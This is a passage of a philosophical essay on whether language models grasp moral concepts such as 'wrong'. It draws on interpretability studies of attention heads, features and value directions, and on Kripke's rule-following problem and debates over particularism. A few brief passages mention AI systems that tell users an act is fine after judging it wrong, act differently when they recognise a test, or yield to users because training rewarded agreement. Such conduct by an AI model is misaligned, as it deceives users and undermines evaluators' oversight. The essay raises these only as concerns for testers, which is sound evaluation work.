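Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for the parts of 14 fairly small models that determine how they complete sentences like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. For comparison, they also wrote pairs about other standards, such as manners (greeting or avoiding the host of a party) and evidence (verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it). Five people rated the pairs without knowing the study's purpose, and 227 pairs passed.

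The researchers then ran the worse phrase through a model but replaced one attention head's output with its output for the better phrase. Attention heads are the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words. If the answer moved towards approval, that head contributed to the verdict. In each model, the researchers had already identified ten heads that seemed to be specialised for morality. On the new pairs, those heads accounted for the same share of the effect for manners, prudence, taste and evidence as for morality (ratio 1.00, 97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07).

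The heads do matter to moral judgement. Liga and colleagues also used 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, half of them acceptable and half not. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' scores for the two halves by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random.

They also examined *features*, which are directions in a network's activity that a separate program extracts. The features that had looked moral mostly responded to the word "morally". They were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a phrase about cruelty or theft. Labelling them "wrongness" after the first round of tests would have been incorrect.

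None of this shows that the models have no moral concepts. Llama uses the same neurons to add months and numbers, and a person may well use some of the same faculties to judge a theft and a rude remark. When Liga and colleagues asked which standard a pair involved, the models' top choice among five was right 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models where they tried it, interfering with an internal direction for moral words also weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2% to 11%, and affected other preferences less. So the models have information about which matters are moral, and this information slightly affects their verdicts. But the results give more reason to worry that "wrong" in these models just means "bad in some way", so a tester should include acts that are rude or foolish but not wrong.

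Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) looked for this sort of confusion between kinds of value in another study, *Value Entanglement*. They took 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer drugs, and wrote four versions of each with more and more grammatical errors, then four more with a watch or some other object in the background, its price differing between versions. People's ratings of the sentences' morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

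Many of the models did worse. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. Its ratings of the background objects' value correlated far more strongly with people's moral ratings of the actions (0.73) than with the objects' actual prices. Newer commercial models had little trouble with grammar, but some had the same problem with prices.

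Cho and colleagues then found a direction for moral value by subtracting the model's average activity for 48 bad deeds from its average for 48 good ones. Removing that direction had no reliable effect, so they reversed the model's activity along it, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The correlation between its ratings of economic value and the real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The direction therefore affects moral judgement and had also been distorting judgements about money.

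If the moral ratings had depended on this direction alone, reversing it should have made the model rate good deeds as bad and turned the correlation negative. The correlation stayed at 0.68, so either the model has other ways of reaching its moral ratings or the later layers partly undo the reversal. It would therefore be a mistake to call this direction the model's concept of wrongness. Grammar and price hardly affected the moral ratings, so the interference ran mostly one way. That counts against some far-fetched deviant rules, such as one on which an act is worse if its description contains more mistakes, though the ratings alone were enough to show this.

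### "Wrong" or "widely condemned"

Suppose researchers find a better candidate, a feature F that is active when a model reads about muggings, frauds and torture and inactive when it reads about picnics. Turning F up makes the model more likely to call an act wrong. The label "widely condemned" fits F just as well as "wrong", the label researchers would naturally choose. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) raises the same problem about truth. Researchers have looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, but the statements they use may fit "widely believed by experts" about as well as they fit "true".

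Researchers often use a *probe*, a small program trained to detect some property from a network's activity, but a probe can detect a property that the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment you might work out the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't show that the pond uses the word. Turning F up changes the verdict, so the model does use F, though this doesn't settle what F stands for.

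If F stands for condemnation by the people around them, it should be active for the baker who hides a runaway and inactive for the slave trader who sells a child. If it stands for wrongness, it should be the other way round. The researchers can also turn F up while the model reads about the baker, then ask whether she did wrong and whether her neighbours would invite her to supper. A feature for wrongness should change the first answer and leave the second mostly unchanged.

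To test whether F stands for "wrong" or for "condemned by most people today", the researchers can tell the model about the survey in which most people have no objection to selling children. If the model changes its estimate of public opinion while F stays active for the trader, that is good evidence against the second reading. But F might instead stand for "condemned in the texts the model learned from", which a prompt can't change. To test this, the researchers would have to find an act that those texts hardly ever condemn, give the model a good argument that it is wrong, and see whether F becomes active. Even then, they would need to be confident that the argument was good and that the model hadn't read a similar one before.

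### Several explanations of one network

Some researchers doubt that a network has a single correct explanation. Suppose a tiny network has to detect whether exactly one of two people agreed to a swap. It could check that at least one agreed and that they didn't both agree. Or it could check separately whether only the first agreed and whether only the second did. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical tasks like this one, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found that many different circuits and algorithms could pass the usual tests for explaining the same network.

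This non-uniqueness is awkward for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who want an explanation whose steps match the network's own, but it matters less for the question about rules. The two ways of checking the swap give the same answer in all four possible cases, so a tester who can't decide between them still knows what the network will answer. Non-uniqueness is a problem for the question about rules only if some explanations that pass the tests predict different answers in untested cases.

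To show that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a mapping from the network's activity to the algorithm's steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as you like, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any network counts as carrying out almost any algorithm. They also found mappings that scored perfectly for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task the algorithm was meant to solve.

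If a model's internal state is different for every case, someone could write an enormous table that translates each state into a step of whatever algorithm they prefer. The table might translate the state for the parliament as "more than a million people, so check whether it was legal". The model would then count as following wrong*, but only because whoever wrote the table built that rule into it.

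The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, and Feucht and colleagues used simple ones. They have good reason to think their mappings capture something real. The dials they identified from plain addition also let them change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours in the way they had predicted. We would have no reason to expect that from a table made up to fit one set of cases. This is strong evidence about how the model computes. But Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes the simple mapping the one that fixes the rule, and simplicity can't settle that for a network any more than it could for Anna.

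### Whether internal findings need behaviour

Even if a feature is correctly labelled as representing wrongness, its activity doesn't show that the model judges something to be wrong. The feature might be active because the model is processing the question "Was it wrong?" or the sentence "She did nothing wrong". To know the model's verdict on the parliament, a tester needs to know the model's attitude to the whole proposition that the parliament acted wrongly.

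The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should try to identify an AI system's propositional attitudes, including beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence. People mainly explain one another in these terms, and he expects the same terms to be central to explaining AI systems. He challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would record all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. A tester could use such a log to find, for instance, that a model had judged an act wrong and then told the user it was fine.

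Friedman and Duede doubt that current methods can provide one. They are especially concerned with the difference between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent, and argue on that basis throughout the trial, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and change little between settings, whereas what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. A probe that reads a model's activity on a fixed set of sentences would probably give the same result for both. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the evidence and the stakes and watch what the model does. A model working for a shop might treat "it is wrong to give refunds after thirty days" as settled for the duration of the job, and a tester relying on a probe could easily mistake this for a moral judgement.

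They draw a parallel with research on electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. For a long time, scientists studied these fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, the scientists realised that such broad signals mostly come from other fish and that prey produce narrow, local ones. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

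Friedman and Duede are right that behaviour has to guide the labelling. The heads that Liga and colleagues studied looked specific to morality until the researchers compared morality with manners and evidence, and inspecting the weights would not have suggested that comparison. Friedman and Duede propose severe tests of behaviour in many kinds of conversation instead, but they admit that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. A tester who can't stage the other setting needs another source of evidence. They also accept that research on internal mechanisms is worth doing, and Chalmers wants to interpret a system's mechanisms and its behaviour together. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much today's internal methods can contribute, and so far the moral studies favour Friedman and Duede's view.

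### Searching for a hidden exception

If a model follows wrong*, as a tester might suspect, it must be able to detect that an act affects a million people or more, and this must change how much legality matters to its verdict. Researchers could copy the internal signal for "two million people" from the parliament case into the case of someone who crosses an empty road against the lights. An illegal act that affects two million people is wrong*, so a model that follows wrong* should switch its verdict to "wrong". If the signal demonstrably reaches the parts that produce the verdict and the verdict doesn't change, the model probably isn't following wrong*. If the same signal also carries larger numbers, researchers can raise it to ten million or a billion without inventing a plausible story for each.

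In this example, asking about the parliament would take less work and be nearly as good. The internal test is more valuable when nobody can create the situation that matters, such as one where a model really controls a power grid. It could also help with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because researchers might find the signal for "this is a test" and switch that signal off.

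An exception can still escape such a search. The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on arithmetic, but they measured this on 100 calculations for each operation. A rule that applied to one calculation in a million could lie entirely in the rest of the network without affecting the figure. Arvan has a point here, but it concerns how much of a model researchers have explained so far. Nanda and colleagues explained nearly everything their network did, over every input it could accept. Nobody has come close to this for a model that can discuss the ethics of building a dam.

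Even if somebody did, they would still need an argument to get from the mechanism to a concept. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein go through the main philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something. Depending on the theory, the state must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in sensible reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, or result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five conditions. This is a good reason to think that F represents something, but it doesn't yet tell us whether F represents wrongness or condemnation. F carries information about both, since the two usually go together, and it affects the model's answers in the same way whichever label we give it.

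Selection looks more promising because it also provides a standard for faults, but it may still leave open which rule a system follows. A heart that stops pumping is faulty because hearts were selected for pumping, regardless of what any designer intended. Similarly, part of a network might be faulty if it fails to do what training selected it for. But training selected F because it helped to predict a finite amount of text. F would have helped just as much whether its job was to detect wrong acts, acts that people call wrong, or wrong* acts, as long as the text contained no case on which these differ. The same problem applies to Llama's 28 neurons, since the training text contained only finitely many sums.

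The engineer with the two calculators doesn't have this difficulty. People buy calculators to add, so she can say that the one with the comparing circuit is a defective adding machine rather than a working quadding machine.

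## Shared practice and irreducible meaning as replies to the sceptic

Kripke's own reply to the sceptic, like the engineer's verdict on the calculators, depends on other people. He asks when the rest of us may say that Anna means plus, instead of looking for a fact that makes her mean it.

Roughly, he answers that we may say Anna means plus if her answers agree with ours in enough cases, especially the simple ones, and her mistakes aren't often bizarre. Someone who answers 115 to 68 + 57 has probably forgotten to carry but was otherwise adding as we do, whereas someone who answers 5 was doing something else. Kripke calls this a *sceptical solution* because it accepts the sceptic's claim that no fact makes statements like "Anna means plus" true.

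Statements such as "he means plus" can still be useful. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a customer who wants five apples needs to know which grocers count as she does and which have quus-like habits. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, thinks this reduces "he means plus" to an honorific that we use to welcome the grocer into the community without implying that he is really following a rule.

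### The charge of incoherence

Boghossian, in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, and several philosophers since have argued that the sceptical solution assumes what it denies. Suppose Kripke's view is that statements about meaning are all false but worth making. J. L. Mackie similarly thought that moral judgements were false but helped people cooperate when their sympathies were too limited. When we made statements about meaning, we would follow a rule such as "say that someone means plus only if her answers mostly agree with ours". But on this view nobody ever follows any rule, including that one.

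Perhaps statements about what someone means don't describe anything, and saying that Ben means wrong by "wrong" is more like admitting him to a club. Even so, there must be a difference between admitting the right people and admitting the wrong ones. The sceptic can suggest that until 2040 the right people are those who agree with us, and after that those who don't. Something has to make agreement with us the condition for admission both before and after 2040, and Kripke has said that nothing does. A defender could reply that people simply accept some speakers and reject others. That describes what a tester does, but it no longer gives her a way to judge whether she was right to accept Ben.

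(The argument also gives moral nihilists a reason to hope that Kripke's sceptic is mistaken. Moral judgements can be false only if they mean something.)

George Wilson reads Kripke in a way that avoids the charge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he distinguishes the claim that no fact of the kind the sceptic demands makes Anna mean plus from the claim that nobody means anything at all. He thinks the solution accepts only the first. The sceptic demands that Anna must have picked out addition in advance, without using language, and attached "+" to it as a standard for all her later answers. Wilson thinks nobody can do that. What people mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time", but there are still facts about it, so "Anna means plus" can be true.

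Critics reply that the sceptic can raise the problem again, because any stretch of time contains only finitely many uses. Adding more people doesn't seem to help either. Blackburn (1984) argues in *The Individual Strikes Back* that Kripke never describes how a rule can be in force for a group if it can't be for one person alone. If nobody in a village has ever heard of an act that affected a million people, the village's verdicts fit wrong* as well as they fit wrong, however many villagers there are.

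### A reformer among the Quakers

Moral communities change their minds, sometimes after a member has rejected their judgments. In 1738, when many leading Quakers in Philadelphia owned slaves, Benjamin Lay came to their yearly meeting with a sword and a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice. He denounced slave-owning, ran the sword through the book and spattered the people near him with what looked like blood. The Quakers disowned him. In 1776 the same yearly meeting decided to disown members who refused to free their slaves.

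Kripke makes agreement with the community a condition for crediting someone with a concept, but this doesn't imply that Lay lacked the concept of wrongness in 1738, when he disagreed with other Quakers about slavery. Suppose a tester had put 400 cases to Lay, twelve of them about slavery. He could have disagreed with the other Quakers about all twelve and still agreed with them on 97% of the list, including the simple cases of murder, theft and perjury. He also argued as they did. His book against slavery called Quaker slave-owners apostates, accusing them of betraying a religion they claimed to share with him. Kripke allows that someone who gets a sum wrong may still agree with us in procedure, and Lay agreed with the other Quakers in much the same sense.

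But the conditions let the community decide which cases are simple and which answers are bizarre. This hardly matters in arithmetic, but it can matter in morality. A slave-owner in 1738 might have thought it simple that a man may keep what he has paid for, and many people thought Lay was mad. A reformer who rejected more of the community's verdicts than Lay did, and its ways of arguing too, would be more likely to seem to mean something else by his words, even if he was right.

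The conditions also don't determine who was right. Kripke warns that his solution is not a theory on which the correct answer to a sum is whatever most people would say. A similar theory of morality would make slave-owning permissible for Quakers in 1738 and wrong in 1776. McDowell (1984) makes a related objection to Crispin Wright's reading of Wittgenstein, on which nothing settles how a word applies to a new case before speakers agree about it. He calls the result "a kind of idealism". Wilson's reading may have the same problem. If the meaning of "wrong" was still being settled in 1738, it seems that Lay would have been mistaken had the Quakers eventually agreed that slave-owning was permissible.

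Pettit describes such disputes better. On his account, people who learn words from one another take a disagreement to show that at least one of them isn't judging properly, but they don't have to assume that it is the one in the minority.

### Correction and scoring

Under Kripke's conditions, we may say that a language model means wrong by "wrong" if it agrees with people in most simple cases and makes few bizarre mistakes. People keep applying these conditions to Anna as they deal with her, and can stop saying that she means plus if she starts answering 5 to addition problems. A benchmark of a few thousand questions may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks, because it stops after a fixed set of answers.

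Disagreement also has different consequences in the two settings. When Ben and the tester disagree about the dam, they can argue, and either of them may concede. On a benchmark, he just loses a mark. Lay would have lost twelve marks, and nothing he said could have changed the answer key. People sometimes correct a benchmark, as Zhu and Lazar did when they had thousands of marking criteria rewritten. But the models whose scores rose had no part in the discussion.

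If Ben accepts that he was wrong about the dam, he will probably judge the next one differently, but when a user corrects a model, the effect may last only until the conversation ends. Koch notes in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that most models don't add what users type to their training data. Developers may use such corrections to train a later version, so if anything takes part in a continuing practice, it may be the series of models rather than any one of them.

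Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no rise in capability would by itself make a model a participant. At present, only people judge whether a model's answer is correct and are accountable for the consequences, and the answer counts for something only if people take it up. To commit herself to a claim, a speaker must be in a position where others can challenge her, penalise her and stop trusting her word. Fenoglio says that no benchmark could detect such a position, because it is not an ability. (Similarly, no medical examination can show that someone is married.) He leaves open whether future institutions could put an AI system in that position.

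Fenoglio is probably right about responsibility, but it is less clear what follows about concepts. He relies on Kripke's argument that nothing about an isolated system settles how it ought to go on, which is just as true of an isolated person. Kripke allows us to say that Robinson Crusoe follows rules alone on his island, because we then judge him by our own community's standards. If we can do that even though nobody on the island challenges or penalises him, nothing in the sceptical solution seems to stop us from applying our standards to a model. Fenoglio could reply that Crusoe would have to answer for himself as soon as a ship arrived.

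### Whether models inherit what words refer to

Koch connects models to human practice differently. He starts from a theory of names that Kripke proposed in *Naming and Necessity*, before his book on rules. Parents name a baby and use the name with their friends, and it passes from speaker to speaker. In Koch's example, Martha has been living with an isolated tribe and has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama wasn't born in the United States. This is the only thing she has heard about him, and it is false. But if she asks whether he is still alive, she is asking about Obama, because the name has reached her through a chain of speakers that goes back to him.

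Kripke adds that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If you hear of Napoleon and give the name to your pet aardvark, you aren't talking about the emperor. This looks like a problem for language models, since Koch assumes for the sake of argument that they have no intentions. He replies that the intention matters only because it keeps later uses in line with earlier ones. Training does the same for a model, because developers build it to use words as they are used in its training texts. Koch extends the argument to words like "gold" and "money", which people can introduce by pointing to samples and using the word for anything of the same type.

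*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training doesn't link a model to anyone's use of a name. Training treats internet posts as data about which words tend to follow which, much as a researcher might count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what the books mean. The paper holds that a model's words still refer because its designers meant it to give true answers, just as the makers of a thermostat meant its display to give the true temperature.

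The paper's evidence includes ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence. The objection also seems to prove too much, since one could describe a child's hearing as the processing of changes in air pressure, and children still pick up names. Koch's argument requires that the way people used a name explains how the model uses it, and it does.

Other philosophers think that only chatbots that have learned from human feedback can refer. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that this training might leave a model unchanged, because the model was already as good as it could be. He finds it absurd that this model would refer while an identical copy that had skipped the training would not. But history alone can make a difference between identical things, as it does between a real banknote and a perfect forgery. Koch's view has a similar consequence, since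 the words of an exact duplicate of a model that came about by accident would have no link to human speakers.

Koch doesn't discuss moral words. "Wrong" would fit his account most easily if wrong acts belonged to a single type, as samples of gold do, so that people could point to some murders and thefts and use "wrong" to mean anything of that type. Whether wrong acts belong to a single type is controversial. A more modest proposal is that "wrong" in a model's output refers to whatever it refers to in the writing the model was trained on. This doesn't require wrong acts to belong to a single type, but it assumes that the writers were talking about the same thing, which Dogramaci's view of whole societies puts in doubt. And if Kripke's sceptic is right, people's words have no definite meaning for the model's words to inherit.

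Even if the proposal is correct, a tester can infer very little from it about what a model will say. Martha can talk about Obama while believing only falsehoods about him, and a model could refer to wrongness while calling every theft permissible. It would have the concept of wrongness in roughly the way Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis. The proposal gives the tester a reason to treat an odd verdict as a mistake about wrongness rather than a correct judgement about wrong*, but no reason to rely on the model's verdicts.

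Training can also break the link. Koch accepts that developers could build a system that departs from human usage. Suppose a company rewards a model for calling requests "wrong" exactly when they break the company's terms of service. In time, the model's use of "wrong" may have nothing to do with wrongness. A tester who relied on inheritance would therefore need to know about the later stages of training as well as the texts the model first learned from.

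### Meaning as a basic fact

Anna could reply that she means plus, and that this fact about her doesn't consist in anything else. Philosophers call this view *non-reductionism*. Kripke considers it briefly and calls it "desperate". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could cover the right answer to every possible sum, and how Anna could know, without inferring it from anything, that she was in such a state.

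Boghossian thinks Kripke needs to show that the very idea of an irreducible state of meaning is flawed, and that he gives no argument for this. Boghossian takes the contents of thoughts to be basic, but he doesn't find this plausible for the meanings of words. A tester is concerned with thoughts, because she asks Ben about "wrong" to find out how he thinks about the parliament.

McDowell holds that the sceptic's problem rests on a mistaken assumption that understanding always requires an interpretation. This assumption leads to the sceptic's regress, in which he asks how Anna interprets "count" and then how she interprets her explanation. One of Wittgenstein's examples is a signpost. A walker who grew up with signposts sees one and turns left, without first ruling out the possibility that the arrow points from its tip to its tail. She has learned a custom, and McDowell holds that this custom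 cannot be described in terms that leave out meaning.

This may stop the regress, but we can still ask what makes turning left correct. The answer "that's what the signpost means" is true but not very helpful. Some non-reductionists try to say more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Claudine Verheggen argues that having thoughts requires the idea that one could be mistaken, and that people can get this idea only by talking with someone else about a world they share. She doesn't require them to mean the same things by their words. On her view, Lay needed people to argue with, even if they never agreed with him.

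Ginsborg takes a position between non-reductionism and dispositionalism. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, she compares a child who counts by twos with a parrot that has learned to say "green" when it sees something green. Both respond as their training and nature lead them to. But the child also regards "42" as the appropriate thing to say after "40", in a basic sense that doesn't depend on any rule. Ginsborg proposes that Anna means plus because she is disposed to give the sum and, each time, to regard that answer as appropriate in light of her earlier ones. Anna makes a mistake when her answer differs from the one she is disposed to regard as appropriate.

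Another child might feel just as strongly that 43, not 42, comes next. Ginsborg has no neutral principle for deciding between them, and doesn't think she needs one, because 42 fits and 43 doesn't.

That is much easier to accept about counting than about slavery. The calm slave trader is disposed to call the sale of a child permissible, and to regard this as in keeping with his earlier verdicts. So Ginsborg's account, like Warren's, seems to imply that the sale isn't wrong in the trader's sense of "wrong".

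Her comparison does suggest a test, in which the tester tells Ben that he should have called the parliament's act permissible and sees whether he is puzzled and stands his ground. The same test shows less about a language model, because it has learned from text in which many people stand their ground. If the model gives way, that may only be because its training rewarded it for agreeing with users.

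### Verdicts as symptoms

If grasping a concept is a basic fact, Ben's verdicts are only symptoms of his grasp, as a cough is a symptom of pneumonia. However many verdicts the tester collects, she never observes part of the grasp itself, whereas on a dispositional theory she would.

Symptoms can be excellent evidence, and doctors know how often a cough means pneumonia because they can also look for the bacteria. The tester has no comparable way to check how often good verdicts come from real grasp. She can reasonably assume that Ben is like her, but with a model she has to estimate how likely the same verdicts would be without any grasp. Suppose a thinker who grasps wrongness gives the expected verdict 90% of the time, and a skilled imitator without that grasp gives it 80% of the time. Each expected verdict then multiplies the odds that the model grasps wrongness by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125,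 and ten independent ones multiply them by about 3.2. If the imitator gives the expected verdict as often as the thinker does, the odds don't change.

McDowell would object to this description of what the tester does. He thinks that people who share a language can hear what someone means without having to infer it from the noises they make. That may well be true of a conversation between Ben and the tester. But people can also seem to hear meaning where there is none, as when a parrot says "good morning", and the tester needs to know whether the model is another such case.

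Some non-reductionists make the tester's position worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian argued in 2015 that if meanings are definite, facts of other kinds can't determine them. Two people could then match in their behaviour, their brains and their surroundings and still mean different things. So could two copies of one model running side by side, and even a tester with a complete account of the network couldn't tell which copy judged by wrong and which by wrong*. But a non-reductionist can instead hold that any difference in meaning requires some other difference. A tester with good reason to credit one copy with the concept could then credit the other with it too, provided that the two have the same history and surroundings.

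## Whether moral verdicts form a pattern that finite cases can teach

Whatever makes Ben's word mean *wrong*, he learned it from a finite number of cases and now applies it to new ones. If wrong acts have something in common that he could pick up from those cases, his success is no more mysterious than a child's success with "dog". Some philosophers think wrong acts share nothing that anyone could state in non-moral terms, a claim Blackburn named *shapelessness*. The replies from simplicity and natural properties both assume that the ordinary rule is more regular than its rivals, so they depend on whether shapelessness is true.

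### McDowell's outsider

The claim goes back to McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). Non-cognitivists think moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs. As McDowell describes their view, someone who calls an act cruel notices a feature that the act has independently of anyone's values, and also disapproves of it. If so, an outsider could learn which acts a community calls cruel by tracking that feature alone, without trying to understand why its members care.

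McDowell doubts that this is always possible. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes an example from the philosopher Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt or not invite someone to a party, while a painful spinal tap need not be cruel. An outsider who had only physical descriptions of these acts would struggle to say whether it is cruel to laugh at a colleague's stammer. The anthropologist in Golub's honour community was much better placed because she had worked out what its members cared about, even though she didn't share their values.

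R. M. Hare, a non-cognitivist, thought that a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness could still predict what others will call kind, because new examples resemble old ones. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that Hare just assumes we can describe this resemblance without appealing to values, which is what McDowell denies.

McDowell accepts *supervenience*, the principle that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Someone with unlimited patience could therefore list every wrong act, actual or possible, in non-moral terms. But the acts on the list might have nothing in common except being wrong. Wrong* also satisfies supervenience, since two acts that are alike in every non-moral way affect the same number of people and have the same legal status.

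None of this proves that moral concepts are shapeless. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the idea in the literature, and points out that McDowell claims only to remove a prejudice against it. Whether they are shapeless also depends on which moral theory is true. If utilitarians are right, all wrong acts have something in common, which is that they fail to maximise happiness, even though nobody could learn this just by understanding the word "wrong".

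Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, thinks critics have neglected McDowell's use of Wittgenstein. McDowell attacks the idea that understanding a word is a mental mechanism that follows a rail fixed independently of how people respond. Anna's past sums fit endlessly many such rails, so saying that her mind follows one of them doesn't help anyone predict her next answer. Blomberg replies that these considerations apply to language in general. They may even undermine McDowell's argument, because if past use never settles future use, an outsider couldn't master "square" either. Blomberg seems right, so the case for treating "cruel" differently from "square" has to come from examples.

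The examples aren't specific to morality either. Väyrynen suggests that nobody can say what all painful experiences have in common without relying on an understanding of "painful", and that some biological terms for bodily structures may be similar. A structure can keep its role in an animal's development even when the genes or cells behind it change. People still learn "painful" from a finite number of cases, so a word can be learnable even if nobody can define it in other terms.

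### Blackburn's reply

In his reply to McDowell in the same volume, Blackburn accepts that an outsider might not be able to predict how people will use some evaluative words, but he doesn't think this refutes non-cognitivism. "Funny" is one of his later examples. A pun, a pompous speech and a man walking into a lamp post may all make us laugh without having anything else in common, and people can likewise take the same moral attitude to many different kinds of act.

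Blackburn still has to explain consistency in ethics. He answers, in a line Blomberg quotes, that "it worries us if we cannot draw distinctions when we react differently". Someone who condemns one theft and excuses another should be able to point to a difference between them, but can condemn both a theft and a betrayal without finding a non-moral feature that the two share.

The requirement is sensible, but it doesn't exclude deviant rules. A man who follows wrong* can point to the numbers to explain why he condemns the expulsion of a hundred people but accepts the lawful expulsion of two million. We would reply that the larger number makes the expulsion worse, but that is a moral judgement, not a complaint about consistency.

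Blackburn also expects most moral concepts to have a non-moral shape, because concepts with such a shape are easier to teach and learn. This is some reason to expect a pattern in the moral concepts people pass on to their children, but a weaker reason to expect one in the correct answers to moral questions, which don't have to be easy to teach.

### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). One of their examples concerns a broken promise. We judge that breaking it was wrong, then change our minds when we learn that it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. Each new non-moral fact affects the verdict. Their argument from learning runs roughly as follows:

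1. People learn "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply these words to new cases, and they don't do so at random.
3. If the cases had nothing in common beyond having the same moral word applied to them, nobody could go on from the old cases to the new ones.
4. So the cases must have something in common that learners can pick up.
5. Moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like in non-moral respects, so what the cases have in common must also be non-moral.

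The learner doesn't have to be able to state the pattern. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus" long before anyone tells them a rule for ordering adjectives.

McDowell's defenders can accept the argument as far as step 4 and say that what the cases have in common is moral. A child who sees that kicking a dog and mocking a stammer are both cruel has noticed a real similarity, though she could not describe it without a word like "cruel". Jackson, Pettit and Smith think this conflicts with the platitude that words apply to things because of how things are. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2013) argues that their objection is less compelling than it first appears. The platitude seems to require that something non-moral makes each wrong act wrong, but not that the same thing makes all of them wrong. Step 5 therefore needs further support, although the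 earlier steps still count against the idea that moral verdicts have no pattern.

### Dancy's particularism

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of *particularism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of the view is that there may be some moral principles, but moral thought doesn't depend on them to be rational. Dancy's main reason for particularism is that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. The pleasure guests will get from a party is a reason to hold it, but the pleasure a crowd will get from a dogfight seems to make the dogfight worse.

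There may still be a pattern, because a feature's significance can change from case to case even under a short general rule. For example, driving on the left is sensible in Leeds and dangerous in Lyon, but the rule "drive on the same side as everyone else" covers both cities.

In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy responds to the argument from learning. He accepts for the sake of argument that we learn moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must be similar in a way that only a believer in principles can accept. Blomberg reports that Dancy appeals to neural networks and to prototype theories, according to which people classify things by their resemblance to typical examples. A penguin is a bird although it can't fly or sing like a robin. A child might similarly recognise a new kind of cruelty by its resemblance to several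 familiar ones, even if no single feature is common to them all.

Dancy's answer explains how someone could learn a moral concept without learning a principle, but it is less clear that it explains how they could do so if moral verdicts had no pattern. If learners compare cases in much the same way and so reach the same verdicts on new cases, their verdicts have a pattern, even if describing it would take thousands of comparisons. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need only a pattern that people can learn, so Dancy's answer is more convincing against the demand for short principles than against their argument.

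### Whether meaning needs general rules

Dancy extends particularism to meaning. He accepts that a word's uses follow a kind of rule, but thinks nobody could state it in full. If he is right, we shouldn't expect a general rule for "wrong", because even "bachelor" doesn't have one.

Whiting (2007), in *Defending Semantic Generalism*, finds Dancy's arguments unconvincing. The rule "apply 'bachelor' only to unmarried adult men" seems to let us call the Pope a bachelor, which sounds wrong. But we can improve the rule by requiring that the men also be eligible to marry, and Dancy hasn't shown that such improvements must always fail.

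Another of Whiting's examples is the rule that a stool is a piece of furniture designed for sitting on, without back support. This leaves open whether a log by a campfire counts as furniture, and whether rolling it into place with your foot counts as designing it. Whiting replies that a rule can specify which conditions something must meet without specifying when it meets them.

Whiting's defence of rules doesn't settle the dispute about morality, as he acknowledges. The rule for "cruel" might be "apply it to acts that show callous indifference to suffering". This rule is general, but it contains the evaluative word "callous". Ben could therefore have a good rule for a moral word even if the acts it covers form no pattern that can be described in non-moral terms.

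### Networks that learn from moral cases

In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini reported an experiment on Dancy's suggestion about neural networks. He trained small networks to classify cases of killing and letting die as morally acceptable or unacceptable, giving them examples with verdicts but no stated principles. The networks could then classify some new cases. He concluded that a system might classify many cases without consulting principles, but that principles better explain how people *re*classify a case after comparing it with others.

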